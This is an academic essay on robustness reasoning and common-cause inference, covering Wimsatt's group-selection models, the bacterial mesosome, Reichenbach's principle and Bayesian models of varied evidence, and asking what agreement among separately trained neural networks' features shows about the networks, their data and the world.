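Everyone in this debate accepts that agreement among measurements can support a hypothesis, but they dispute whether agreement among models can support one in the same way. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins that models may agree because of something they have in common, which needn't be anything in the world. In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) warned against uncritically applying the reasons for trusting one kind of robustness to another. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen (2012) present Woodward as arguing that agreement among models would justify belief only if the modeller had tried every possible set of assumptions, which nobody can do.

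Cartwright (1991), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness*, raised a different objection. She wrote that models of the same thing "do not constitute independent instruments doing different things" but are different ways of doing one thing. Unlike two thermometers, which can both be working properly, the models are often rivals and sometimes contradict each other, so at most one of them can be correct.

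Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that the same rule applies to models and measurements. Suppose we want to know whether an object that has been falling for one second is moving at about 10 metres per second. We could point a radar gun at it, or we could calculate the speed from a model of gravity. Either result can raise our confidence, provided that we have reason to trust the gun or the model. The combined strength of the two results is

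R = s × r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the probability of the radar reading if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The ratio r₂ is the same for the model's result, and R is the same for both results together. The factor s compares how strongly the two results are associated when the hypothesis is true with how strongly they are associated when it is false.

If each result is ten times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, and the two succeed or fail independently, s is 1 and R is 100. If the second result duplicates the first, s is 0.1 and R stays at 10. The calculation is the same whether a result comes from an instrument or a model.

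Dethier replies to Cartwright that the assumptions of two models can contradict each other without their results doing so. Newton's physics and Einstein's rest on incompatible assumptions, yet both give very accurate answers to a wide range of questions. The calculation uses the chance that a result is accurate, and a model with false assumptions can still give accurate results. Dethier also accuses the critics of comparing the best experimental case, Perrin's, with some of the weakest cases of modelling. Experiments that all rely on one doubtful instrument have the same weakness as models that all rely on one doubtful simplification.

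Economists often face this problem, because many of their models contain assumptions made only to keep the mathematics manageable. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, separate these *tractability assumptions* from the *substantial assumptions*, which describe the causes the economist cares about. For example, a model of why firms cluster in cities may use an unrealistic but convenient formula for the cost of transport. If firms still cluster when the economist tries other formulas, the result is less likely to come from the original formula alone, and the conclusion is somewhat safer, as long as the substantial assumptions are roughly right.

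Kuorikoski and colleagues based their case on the idea that the models' errors are independent. Harris (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies*, argued that this kind of independence can't support their case. Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts her criticism but maintains that agreement between models can still raise our confidence a little without independence. To be highly confident, he says, we would have to show independence for every false assumption.

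Dethier seems right about the rule, but the critics are right that s is often low for models and hard to estimate. Dethier largely grants this, and mentions climate models, which are so complicated that nobody can say exactly how much evidence their agreement provides.

### Twelve models that agreed

Wimsatt's main example of *false robustness* comes from evolutionary biology. Group selection is natural selection among groups. A trait that leaves an animal with fewer offspring might still spread if groups with many such animals did better than other groups. By the 1970s most leading theorists doubted that this mattered much, and mathematical models supported them. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve models. In almost all of them, group selection had a significant effect only under extreme conditions that would seldom occur in nature. The models looked like a clear example of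 Levins's method, since most of the simplifying assumptions differed from model to model.

Wade had also tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles. It worked in the same direction as individual selection in some experiments and against it in others. Group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection across a wide range of conditions. Because of this result, Wade returned to the models and found five widely shared assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Wimsatt reports that the assumptions were all biologically unrealistic, and that each on its own made group selection look much weaker.

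One of these assumptions was that selection acts on alternative versions of a single gene. Wade's beetle experiments showed individual and group selection acting on traits that depend on several genes. Another assumption was that individual and group selection always act in opposite directions, which is also untenable for such traits.

A third assumption amounted to random mating within a population. In a model of groups, this makes the inherited differences between groups blend, and the geneticist Ronald Fisher had shown in 1930 that such blending makes evolution practically impossible. In the models, groups could also differ in how long they lasted but not in how many new groups they produced, although differences in reproduction matter far more to selection than differences in lifespan. Wade showed that the remaining assumption was also incorrect.

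Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish to discredit it can't explain why they all made assumptions that worked against it. Wimsatt blames a habit of thought that the modellers shared whatever their view of group selection. Biologists were used to explaining wholes by their parts and thought of a group as merely a collection of individuals, so they simplified away the properties that groups have as groups.

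The usual check would probably have missed the problem. A modeller who suspected one of the five assumptions could have replaced it and run the model again. But at least two of the others would still have been in place, each with a strong effect in the same direction, so the answer might well have stayed the same. It took an experiment that relied on none of the five to expose the mistake. (An experiment on laboratory beetles can't show how common group selection is in the wild, but it did show that the models were a bad reason to dismiss it.)

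### The bacterial mesosome

Laboratory methods can also share a mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes kept finding a folded pocket of membrane inside bacteria. They named it the *mesosome* and proposed several functions for it, including a part in cell division. Most of them had preserved the cells with chemicals. When later researchers froze the cells rapidly instead, they found few or no mesosomes, and by the mid-1980s most biologists had concluded that the preparation was producing them.

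Philosophers disagree about how the biologists reached this conclusion. Sylvia Culp argued in the 1990s that they had used robustness, because several techniques that relied on different assumptions all indicated that the mesosome wasn't there, while the evidence for it depended heavily on one kind of preparation. Robert Hudson, who also rejects the usual account of Perrin, argued that the biologists had instead worked out which preparation was reliable and accepted its results. Eronen reports that Hudson makes the same argument about several other apparent cases of robustness.

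Hudson is right that biologists could not have settled the question by counting observations, since for years most observations favoured the mesosome. But this is a problem only for a crude version of robustness. Schupbach (2018) offers a better one in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. As Houkes and colleagues describe it, a new test is valuable when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Examining a few quickly frozen bacteria could show whether the chemicals were creating the mesosome, which examining a hundred more chemically treated ones could not. The biologists still needed some reason to think that freezing altered the cells less, so Hudson's emphasis on reliability seems correct here.

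### Detector, model or specimen

To apply Wimsatt's test to neural networks, we have to decide what role a network plays in the comparison. It could be a detector, like a thermometer; a model, like Schelling's checkerboard; or a specimen, like one of Barlow and Levick's cats.

Suppose we show one photograph to ten image classifiers, and in each of them a curve detector responds to the same patch. The networks are acting as detectors, and their agreement is good evidence that the patch contains a curve. Realists about the world extend this reasoning to training. They think that if many networks learn to respond to curves, curves are probably something worth responding to in the world. Both inferences require the networks' errors to be unconnected. If a hundred networks all learned to recognise horses by a picture agency's logo, they would share the same error, like thermometers from one faulty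 batch, and their agreement would add little evidence.

Researchers can also use an image network as a simplified model of an animal's visual system. The model's assumptions are its layer layout, training photographs, task and training procedure, and a feature that forms during training is one of its results. If high-low frequency detectors form in networks with very different layouts, they probably don't depend on any particular layout. They may depend instead on something all the networks share, such as having to sort photographs into categories. Whether brains also contain these detectors depends on whether brains resemble the networks in that respect, and the best way to find out is to examine brains.

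Most researchers who look for features treat the network as the object of study and use SAEs, artificial images and experiments that remove a direction to detect what is inside it. If they find curve detectors in four networks with different designs, they have learned that curve detectors are widespread among image networks, which is a different claim from saying that the curve detector in any one of these networks is real.

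Something can be real without being widespread. In Chughtai and colleagues' experiments, networks that had learned clock arithmetic used different values of k, the number of times the dial winds round the circle. One network might really compute with k = 7 even if no other network did. A survey that kept only what all the networks had in common would miss this. Wimsatt describes a similar problem with pictures of Mars. Scientists combined many images so the random noise would average out, but the processing also removed the moon Deimos because it was never in the same place twice. They knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to restore it.

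Something can also appear in many specimens without being real in any of them. Biologists saw mesosomes in many bacteria because the method they used to prepare the specimens created the mesosomes. Similarly, a tool for finding features might produce curve detectors in every network it was applied to, whether or not the networks used them. Applying the tool to more networks would not reveal this, but a different kind of test on one of them might.

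Realists can fairly reply that agreement among specimens still counts against accidents. Suppose an analyst's method has a 10% chance of turning up a convincing feature by luck in any one network where none exists, and a 10% chance of being biased so that it turns up that feature in every network. If the analyst finds the feature in one network, luck and bias are both serious worries. If the analyst finds it in five, the chance that luck produced all five is 1 in 100,000, but testing more networks does not reduce the chance that the method is biased. Dethier makes the general point that repeating an experiment reduces random error, while changing the instrument reduces the error that comes from the instrument.

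If the networks also differ in design, their agreement is some evidence that the feature does not come from an interaction between the method and one particular design.

But "accident" can mean two things here. The analyst may have found, by chance, a pattern that the network doesn't use, in which case the feature isn't real in that network. Or the network may have developed the feature because of its random starting weights and now rely on it. Finding the feature in other networks is evidence against both kinds of accident, but only the first kind would make the feature unreal. If a curve detector formed in just one network because of unusual starting weights, removing it could still change how that network classifies a picture of a clock.

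## Inferring a common cause from agreement

When the same feature appears in many networks, luck soon becomes an implausible explanation. Something made the networks alike, and the third premise of the convergence argument, attribution, depends on what it was. Hans Reichenbach, whose idea Salmon used to interpret Perrin, proposed a general rule for inferring the cause of a coincidence. The rule has exceptions, but a weaker version holds despite them and is easier to apply to networks.

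### Reichenbach's principle

In one of Reichenbach's examples, the leading man and leading lady of a small travelling theatre company are each seldom ill, but they tend to be ill on the same nights. Neither infects the other. They usually eat at the same restaurant, and bad food there sometimes makes them both ill.

In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of being ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%.

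In general, suppose that events A and B occur together more often than chance allows, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Reichenbach's principle is that if neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause C that meets four conditions:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The upright bar means "given". The two equations mean that C *screens off* A from B. Once we know whether C happened, learning whether A happened doesn't change the probability of B. For example, a manager who hears only that the leading man is ill should raise the estimated probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%. But a manager who already knows that the food was bad should estimate that probability at 80%, whether or not the leading man is ill. The two inequalities mean that A and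 B are each more likely if C happened.

The principle applies to patterns, not to particular nights. When both actors are ill on the same night, there is an 88% chance that the food was bad, but they may have fallen ill separately.

### Coincidences without a common cause

Elliott Sober's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001) gives a famous counterexample to Reichenbach's common cause principle. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising, for unrelated reasons. In Sober's table of eight years, both are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four, so they are high together half the time. If they were statistically independent, as the principle requires of causally unrelated events, they would be high together only a quarter of the time.

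Kevin Hoover replied that this is only an association in a sample, whereas the principle concerns correlations between events with well-defined probabilities. This year's sea level is usually close to last year's, so eight years of records aren't eight independent observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this defence may also exclude Reichenbach's own example, because an actor who is ill on Monday is more likely to be ill on Tuesday.

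A defender could instead insist that there is a hidden common cause. San Pedro, in an article also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, discusses the theorem that we can always extend the description of a situation to include an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. In Sober's table, "it is year five or later" already meets them. But a date doesn't raise sea levels or bread prices, so meeting the conditions isn't enough to make something a cause. Interpretability researchers can run into the same problem when they compare snapshots of a network during training, because any two features that grow steadily stronger will be correlated across the snapshots, even if nothing else connects them.

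Quantum physics provides a harder case, in which the natural common-cause explanation of agreement conflicts with experiment. Physicists can produce pairs of photons and measure each photon's polarisation, far apart, along any of three directions. With suitable pairs, the two measurements always agree when they use the same direction. The natural explanation is that the photons left their source with matching instructions, one yes-or-no answer for each direction. With three directions and only two possible answers, at least two directions must share an answer. Measurements along two different directions, picked at random, should therefore agree at least a third of the time. But when the directions are 60 degrees apart, quantum theory predicts agreement only a quarter of the time, and experiments support quantum theory.

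This is a version of Bell's inequality. The reasoning assumes that neither measurement affects the other photon and that the choice of directions is independent of the instructions. The encyclopedia entry *Common Cause Principle* says that, under assumptions like these, no single common cause can explain the correlations in all the directions, though whether each correlation could have its own common cause is still an open question. This problem doesn't arise for neural networks, but it shows that Reichenbach's principle isn't a truth of logic.

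### Comparing two explanations

Sober proposes comparing how well two explanations predict what we observed, instead of requiring every correlation to have a common cause. Under the *law of likelihood*, an observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if O is more probable on H₁ than on H₂. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂).

When both actors are ill on the same night, the likelihood ratio for bad food over good food is 0.64 / 0.01, or 64. For sea levels and bread prices, the ratio is close to 1, because two separate upward trends would make both rise just as surely as a common cause would.

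Likelihoods also help with perfectly universal features, which aren't correlated across networks. If every image network has a curve detector, the probability that any two networks both have one is 1, which equals the product of their individual probabilities. *Sober's Principle of Common Cause and The Problem of Comparing Incomplete Hypotheses* argues, against Sober, that common causes explain correlations and not mere matches. But a match can still be evidence if we can say how probable it would have been without the proposed cause. For curve detectors, that means estimating how often networks would develop them without that cause.

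Biologists face this problem when they ask whether two species share an ancestor. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, prove that a shared trait favours a common ancestor over separate ones if five assumptions hold:

- The trait is equally probable in each species on both hypotheses.
- Ancestors screen off the species from each other.
- None of the probabilities is 0 or 1.
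- Separate ancestors are independent.
- An ancestor with the trait makes it more likely in both descendants, or less likely in both.

These assumptions hold in the standard models of how a trait with two forms evolves, but they can fail. Suppose a trait has three forms. In one species' lineage, natural selection turns form 1 into form 2 and leaves form 3 unchanged. In the other's, it turns form 3 into form 2 and leaves form 1 unchanged. An ancestor has form 2 with a probability of 2%, and forms 1 and 3 with a probability of 49% each. If the two species share an ancestor, both end up with form 2 only if that ancestor had it, so the probability is about 0.02. If they have separate ancestors, the probability is about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. The similarity therefore favours separate ancestors by 13 to 1.

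When the assumptions hold, rare traits are the best evidence. If the common ancestor is very recent, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. A trait with a probability of 1% favours common ancestry by about 100 to 1, and one with a probability of 50% by only 2 to 1. Charles Darwin made a related point when he called useful similarities "almost valueless" for working out descent. Whales and fish have similar shapes because both swim, so the similarity is weak evidence that they are related.

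A useful similarity can still be strong evidence of a common cause. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, and it is useful to all of them, but biologists count it as strong evidence for common ancestry, probably because many other codes would have worked. Similarly, if separately trained networks all did clock arithmetic with k = 7, we would suspect a hidden connection between them, because other values of k work too.

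Darwin was looking for shared descent, so he had to rule out traits that arose separately because they were useful. Realists about the world look for similarities that arose separately, because these can be evidence of a fact about the world. Whales and fish, for example, are both streamlined because of how water resists movement. Realists hope that networks have curve detectors for the same kind of reason, so they have to rule out shared "ancestry", such as training on the same photographs.

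### What separate networks have in common

At least five things could make separately trained networks alike: structure in the world, the training data, the architecture, the training objective and the analyst's method.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the boldest proposal about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes it as the claim that networks with different designs, objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

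But networks often learn from overlapping data. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that networks' representations were more similar when their datasets or tasks overlapped, and most similar when both did. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for a mathematical reason why systems that learn from similar data should share parts of their internal representations.

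Architecture may matter too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from the same architectural family were more alike, and that family predicted similarity better than training organisation or data source did. This is weak evidence against a shared cause in the data because, as the paper notes, architecture tends to correlate with particular data and tasks. The paper also reports that three of the four models reliably grouped associated concepts, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that look different on the page. This result points towards the data, since we would expect it if the models' similarity came mostly from which words appear together in their training texts.

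The clearest example of an effect of the training objective is *neural collapse*, described in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Near the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives almost the same activations to all images of one category. The category averages also end up equally far apart, so three categories form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have derived this arrangement from the standard measure of error for classifiers plus a small penalty on large weights. Two classifiers could therefore both place cats as far from dogs as from lorries, even though cats are more like dogs. Language models may have a similar bias. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites theoretical work showing that training a model to predict the next piece of text favours representing concepts as directions.

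Finally, the analyst's method can itself produce agreement, as chemical preparation did with the mesosome. An SAE produces a list of directions for any network, so getting a list from each of ten networks is not a discovery about the networks, although particular entries may be.

Several of these causes may operate at once. If two events have two common causes, holding one fixed usually leaves the events correlated because of the other. Finding the same feature in networks trained on different photographs therefore makes it less likely that the data explains the agreement, but the architecture or the method could still be responsible.

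### Ten networks and a heron

Suppose ten networks learn from the same collection of bird photographs, each with a different random seed, and all ten develop a feature that responds to herons standing among reeds. There are three possible explanations. Herons may prefer reeds. The photographs may show herons among reeds only because the photographers worked from a hide in a reed bed. Or each network may have developed the feature by chance.

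To invent some probabilities, say that each network would develop the feature with probability 0.9 if herons prefer reeds, 0.9 if the collection has the quirk, and 0.1 by chance. Assume also that on each explanation the networks develop it independently of one another. The likelihood ratio for the preference over chance is then

(0.9 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

and the ratio for the quirk over chance is the same. But the ratio for the preference over the quirk is

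(0.9 / 0.9)¹⁰ = 1

It would still be 1 with a thousand networks.

The agreement is still some evidence about herons. Suppose we began by giving the preference a 30% chance, the quirk 10% and luck 60%. Finding the feature in one network raises the preference to 64%, and finding it in a second raises it to 74%. The other eight raise it only to 75%, and further networks can't raise it higher. By then we have ruled out luck, and the preference is still three times as probable as the quirk, as it was at the start.

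Mayo (1986), in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, made a similar objection to Cartwright's account of Perrin. If photographs of some person always show a halo round the head, whichever camera or laboratory produces them, we can rule out a pinhole in one film box, but the halo might come from a psychic power or a well-placed mirror. Mayo argues that agreement can show that a result isn't due to chance without showing what caused it. To infer a specific cause, the evidence must be very probable if that cause is responsible and very improbable if it isn't. The ten networks meet the first requirement for the preference but not the second, because of the possible quirk.

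The ratio is 1 only because the two causes produce the feature equally often. If the quirk gave each network a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the ratio for ten networks would be (0.9 / 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the preference. But to use this difference, a researcher would have to know both probabilities quite accurately, and it is hard to see how they could without already understanding where the feature comes from.

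### From the world to the data to the networks

The limit has a simple causal explanation. Herons affect the photographs, and the photographs affect the networks:

world → data → networks

Causal modelling, which generalises Reichenbach's idea, usually assumes the *Causal Markov Condition*. Once we know the direct causes of something, only its own effects can tell us more about it. The data and the details of training are the direct causes of what the networks learn, so, with those details unconnected to herons,

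P(networks | data, world) = P(networks | data)

It follows that

P(world | data, networks) = P(world | data)

The data screen off the networks from the world. Suppose an ornithologist has counted the photographs and found reeds in 80% of the heron pictures. Finding a heron-and-reeds feature in a network trained on those pictures should not make her any surer that herons prefer reeds, and neither should finding it in another hundred such networks.

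This reasoning requires the networks to have learned about herons only from these photographs. It would fail if some of them had first trained on a different collection, or if their designers had built in their own knowledge of birds. Someone must also know what the data contain, including any pattern that bears on the question. Nobody can read a large language model's entire training set, so in practice its features may be the best available evidence about its data, and therefore indirect evidence about the world.

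But this indirect evidence can't be stronger than the data. Suppose the collection would show herons mostly among reeds with probability 0.9 if they prefer reeds, and 0.3 if they don't. A perfect count that found this pattern would support the preference by 3 to 1. Suppose instead that nobody has counted, and that each network develops the feature with probability 0.9 if the pattern is there and 0.1 if it isn't. Finding the feature in one network supports the preference by 2.4 to 1, and finding it in two by 2.9 to 1. Finding it in more networks brings the ratio closer to 3 to 1 but never above it.

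To get past this limit, we need data that reached the networks by another route. Reichenbach imagined people living inside a cube who saw the shadows of birds on the ceiling and matching shadows on a wall. He thought they could infer that something outside was casting both. Sober (2011), in *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world*, argues that Reichenbach began with likelihoods but then switched to an argument that needs prior probabilities. Ten networks trained on one collection of data are like ten people who all watch the ceiling. Training a network on data gathered another way would be more useful, like having someone watch the wall.

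Suppose five of the ten networks learned instead from automatic cameras placed at random along rivers and in fields. If herons prefer reeds, each of these five should still develop the feature with probability 0.9. If the feature arose only because of the photographers' hide, that probability drops to 0.1. Finding the feature in all ten networks would favour the herons' preference over the hide as the explanation by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. If the five new networks all lacked it, the evidence would favour the hide by the same ratio.

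That figure is too high, because the five new networks were all trained on the same collection, which could have its own quirk. If there is even a 5% chance that the cameras' pictures also happen to favour reeds, the ratio can't exceed 20 to 1, however many networks learn from them. Gathering data in a third way would raise the ratio more than training a thousand more networks on either collection.

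It can also be hard to tell whether data came from independent sources. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that systems trained separately on text, images and sound organise their material in similar ways, as do brains, judging by recordings of their activity. They deny that this reveals a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure might instead come from the algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the conditions people live in on Earth. A photographer and a nature writer work in different media, but both may record a heron in the reeds because people find it pleasing to look at, and ignore one in a ploughed field.

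## What it means for lines of evidence to be independent

The convergence argument requires networks to have reached the same features by independent routes. But "independent" has several meanings, and two lines of evidence can be independent in one sense and closely related in another.

### Two reports of one game

In probability theory, two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Lines of evidence don't need to be independent in this sense. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) cites an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson in which a newspaper and a radio station report on the same baseball game. Someone who reads in the paper that the home team won should expect to hear the same on the radio. The two reports are strongly correlated because both depend on what happened in the game.

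Suppose the home team wins half its games, each outlet gets the result right 95% of the time, and the outlets make their mistakes separately. Each outlet then reports a home win half the time. If the reports were unrelated, both outlets would report a home win 25% of the time, but they do so about 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05²).

The same thing happens with any two informative sources. Let h be the probability of a hypothesis. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two sources give a positive report if the hypothesis is true, and q₁ and q₂ the same probabilities if it is false. If the sources make their mistakes separately,

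P(both positive) − P(first positive) × P(second positive) = h(1 − h)(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)

When the question is open, the right-hand side is zero only if one of the sources carries no information about it. So two sources that both track the truth have to be correlated.

A better definition holds the truth fixed. If the home team won, the radio station has a 95% chance of reporting a win whatever the newspaper printed. If the team lost, that chance is 5%, again whatever the newspaper printed. In general, two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ are *conditionally independent* relative to a hypothesis H if

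P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

Once we know whether H is true, learning one report doesn't change the probability of the other. The truth about H is then said to screen off one report from the other, and the likelihood ratios multiply. One report of a win favours a win by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, and two favour it by 361 to 1. By Fitelson's own definition, two reports are independent when each supports H to the same degree whether or not we already know the other. Schupbach notes that screening off guarantees this.

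Whether lines of evidence are conditionally independent depends on which hypothesis we are testing. Two networks trained on the same bird photographs with different seeds can give independent evidence about what the photographs show, because once we know what they show, finding a heron-and-reeds feature in one network need not change how likely we are to find it in the other.

The two networks don't give independent evidence about herons. In the earlier example where nobody had counted the photographs, each network develops the feature 34% of the time even if herons have no preference. If the networks were independent, both would develop it about 12% of the time, but both do so 25% of the time because an odd collection of photographs affects them both. Someone who ignored this would multiply the two networks' ratios of 2.4 to 1 and conclude that together they favour the preference by 5.8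 to 1, when the correct ratio is 2.9 to 1.

### Different methods, linked results

Scientists can rarely check these equations directly, so they usually ask whether their methods rely on different materials, theories and assumptions, which Stegenga and Menon call *ontic independence*. For example, Ian Hacking argued that we can trust what different kinds of microscope show because they use "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

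A famous experiment on heredity lacked this kind of independence. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. They had six kinds of evidence:

- The substance contained the chemical elements in about the proportions expected of DNA.
- Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it.
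- An enzyme that breaks down DNA made it inactive.
- It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does.
- It moved in an electric field as DNA does.
- It had the molecular weight of DNA.

Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract. The chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein, and that protein might have changed the bacteria. If the extract was impure, all six results could be misleading. Avery and his colleagues turned out to be right about DNA, so a shared weakness can undermine an argument without making its conclusion false.

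Stegenga and Menon point out that two methods can safely rely on the same theory if it is as well established as wave optics. Sharing an assumption is a problem when that assumption may well be wrong.

They also show that ontic independence isn't enough. In their example, a detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, a neighbourhood of San Diego. With 100 suspects, their percentages give these numbers:

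| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All suspects | 50 | 50 |
| Blond | 30 | 20 |
| Type A blood | 30 | 20 |
| Blond with type A blood | 10 | 20 |

The blond hair alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does the type A blood alone. But only 10 of the 30 suspects who match both are from La Jolla, so the two together lower the probability to 33%. This happens even though the hair test and the blood test have nothing important in common, because blond hair and type A blood occur together much more often among the suspects from elsewhere.

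In another of their examples, a patient is receiving two drugs. A nurse reports the first and a machine reports the second. Each drug helps such patients, so each report is good news, but the drugs combine into a lethal poison. Stegenga and Menon consider the objection that the reports aren't independent, since the drugs interact. They answer that this changes the definition. It makes independence depend on the details of the case and the hypothesis, whereas philosophers usually treat it as a relation between methods.

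Stegenga and Menon admit that both cases are contrived, and don't claim that such cases are common in science. Conditional independence would rule them out, but researchers often can't tell whether their lines of evidence are conditionally independent. Even when they are, and each result supports the hypothesis by itself, this guarantees only that two results together support the hypothesis more than either one alone. Stegenga and Menon stress that raising the probability of something is far from enough to justify realism about it.

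### When one source is better than two

The *variety-of-evidence thesis* is the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In the simplest version of their model, a source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source is always right. An unreliable source gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

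Suppose we get two positive reports about a hypothesis H. To see how strongly they support it, divide their probability if H is false by their probability if H is true. (This is the likelihood ratio upside down, so a smaller number means stronger support.)

If the reports come from two separate sources, each source gives a positive report with probability (1 − r)a if H is false, since only an unreliable source can make that mistake. If H is true, the probability is r + (1 − r)a. For both reports, the ratio is

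[(1 − r)a / (r + (1 − r)a)]²

If one source gives both reports, it is either reliable both times or unreliable both times. An unreliable source gives two positive reports with probability a², so the ratio is

(1 − r)a² / (r + (1 − r)a²)

If H starts at 50% and r and a are both 0.5, two separate sources give 0.11 and raise H to 90%, while one source used twice gives 0.20 and raises H to 83%, as the thesis predicts. But if r and a are both 0.2, the separate sources give 0.20 and raise H from 50% to 84%, while the single source gives 0.14 and raises it to 88%.

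This happens because a second report from the same source is also evidence about whether that source is reliable. An unreliable source that guesses, giving a positive report one time in five, will give two in a row only 4% of the time. Two positive reports therefore raise the probability that the source is reliable from 20% to 76%. With separate sources, each has given only one positive report, and the probability that each is reliable rises only to 46%.

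Separate sources have a different advantage, since both must be unreliable for both reports to be wrong. When r is 0.5, the initial chance that both are unreliable is 25%, compared with 50% for a single source. When r is 0.2, the chances are 64% and 80%, so the advantage is smaller. The single source is better whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than one half, that is, when an untested source is more likely than not to be a guesser that would give a negative report.

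### Sources that are stuck

Bovens and Hartmann assume that an unreliable source makes a new guess each time, but many faulty instruments repeat the same error. If a kitchen scale reads 200 grams too high, weighing the flour again won't reveal the error. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, therefore treats an unreliable source as systematically biased. With probability a it always gives positive reports, and otherwise it always gives negative ones.

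A second positive report from the same source is then worthless, because a source that is reliable or stuck on "positive" was bound to repeat itself. The ratio is the same as for one report:

(1 − r)a / (r + (1 − r)a)

Two separate sources give the same result as before, since each reports only once. When sources are biased, two separate sources always give stronger support than one source used twice. The table shows the ratios for both models, and smaller numbers again mean stronger support.

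| Where the two positive reports come from | r = a = 0.5 | r = a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sources | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| One source, which guesses if unreliable | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| One source, which is stuck if unreliable | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Claveau's change doesn't save the thesis completely. He found that when two sources share some but not all causes of error, making them slightly more independent can sometimes reduce the support for a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* reports that this happens only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau took his finding mainly as a warning against using very weak sources.

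Claveau and Grenier found exceptions with much better sources by looking at another kind of variety. A source may report on a consequence of the hypothesis rather than on the hypothesis itself. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and has two telltale signs. Each sign appears 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. We look for them with an instrument that has a 75% chance of working, about an 8% chance of being stuck on "positive" and about a 17% chance of being stuck on "negative".

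A positive result for the first sign raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. Testing for the same sign again leaves it at 79%, but a positive result for the other sign lowers it to 67%. The second sign probably won't appear even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive results suggest that the instrument is stuck on "positive". The probability that it is stuck rises from 8% to 39% after the first result and to 67% after the second. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

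Interpretability researchers could easily run into this problem. Finding one rare and surprising feature in a network with a new tool may be exciting, but if the tool goes on to find every rare feature anyone looks for, the most likely explanation may be that it reports them whether or not they exist.

The models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Claveau also share the simplifying assumption that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information, as *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), by Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes, points out. Osimani and Landes's own model treats both reliable and unreliable instruments differently from those two models. In their summary, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they say that how we think of unreliability affects what we can infer from consistent results.

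An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a good instrument is right 90% of the time, while a biased one gives a positive result 97% of the time whatever the truth. We have an 80% chance of holding the good one, and the hypothesis starts at 50%. One positive result raises it to 77%, and a second raises it to 81%. But after ten positives in a row it falls to 74%, and after twenty to 65%. A good instrument should have made a couple of mistakes in twenty tries, so an unbroken run of positives suggests that we have the biased one.

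Networks that learn from the same data are more like Claveau's stuck source than Bovens and Hartmann's guesser. A fresh guess models the effect of the random seed well, since the seed is drawn again for each network. But it is a poor model of a fault in the photographs, such as the picture agency's logo, because that fault is the same for every network.

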